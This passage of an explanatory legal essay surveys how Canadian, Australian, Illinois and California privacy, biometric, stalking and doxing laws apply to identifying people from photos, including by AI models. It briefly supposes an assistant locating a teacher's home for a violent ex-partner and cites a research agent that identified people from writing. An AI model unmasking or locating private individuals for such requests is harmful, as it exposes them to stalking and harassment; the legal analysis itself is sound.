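In Canada, federal and provincial privacy commissioners found in 2021 that Clearview had broken the law by collecting photos of faces from the web without consent. They rejected its argument that the photos were legally "publicly available". In 2025, an Alberta court partly disagreed. It held that the province's narrow definition of public information violated freedom of expression because the definition could also restrict ordinary search engines. However, the court didn't accept that Clearview's purpose was reasonable. That reasoning could help the developer of a general model more than a company that builds a face database.

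Australia treats biometric templates as sensitive information, so organisations normally need consent to collect them. Its privacy commissioner ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting Australians' images, and a tribunal upheld the central finding in 2023. In 2024, the commissioner ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings, which had scanned shoppers' faces to look for people on a banned list. If a face didn't match, Bunnings deleted the data within milliseconds, but the commissioner decided that it had still collected the data. In 2026, a tribunal accepted that Bunnings could scan faces to tackle serious crime, but found that it hadn't told shoppers enough about the scanning. Under the commissioner's approach, a company couldn't defend itself by deleting faceprints immediately, though it might be able to in Illinois.

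### Naming someone without measuring their face

Biometric laws don't cover most other ways of identifying a person. Someone who works out Whitmore's name from a street sign, a school bag or a search for local teachers hasn't measured her body. BIPA also expressly excludes writing samples, demographic data, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. An agent could search for "a tall red-haired teacher with an anchor tattoo" without using any data that BIPA protects. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified people from summaries of their writing.

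General privacy laws partly fill the gap. California's law covers names, addresses and inferences about a person, whatever technique produced them. But it applies only to businesses above a certain size, and it excludes much publicly available information. It treats precise location as sensitive only when the data comes from a device, so it is unclear whether a location that a model infers from the buildings in a photo would count.

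Stalking and harassment laws are more useful against the person asking, because they depend on behaviour instead of technology. Federal law prohibits using online services for a course of conduct that causes someone reasonable fear or substantial emotional distress, if the offender intends to harm, harass or intimidate them. Illinois's stalking law also requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts. A violent ex-partner who used an assistant to find Whitmore's home and then repeatedly waited outside could be guilty under the Illinois law, even if the assistant had identified the house from its front door.

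Since 2024, Illinois has also let people sue over doxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to harm or harass them, or with reckless disregard for that risk. Australia made menacing or harassing doxing a crime in December 2024, and since June 2025 people there have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. These laws could help someone whose name and address a stranger had posted, but they would rarely apply to a stranger who asked a model for a name once out of curiosity and did nothing with it.
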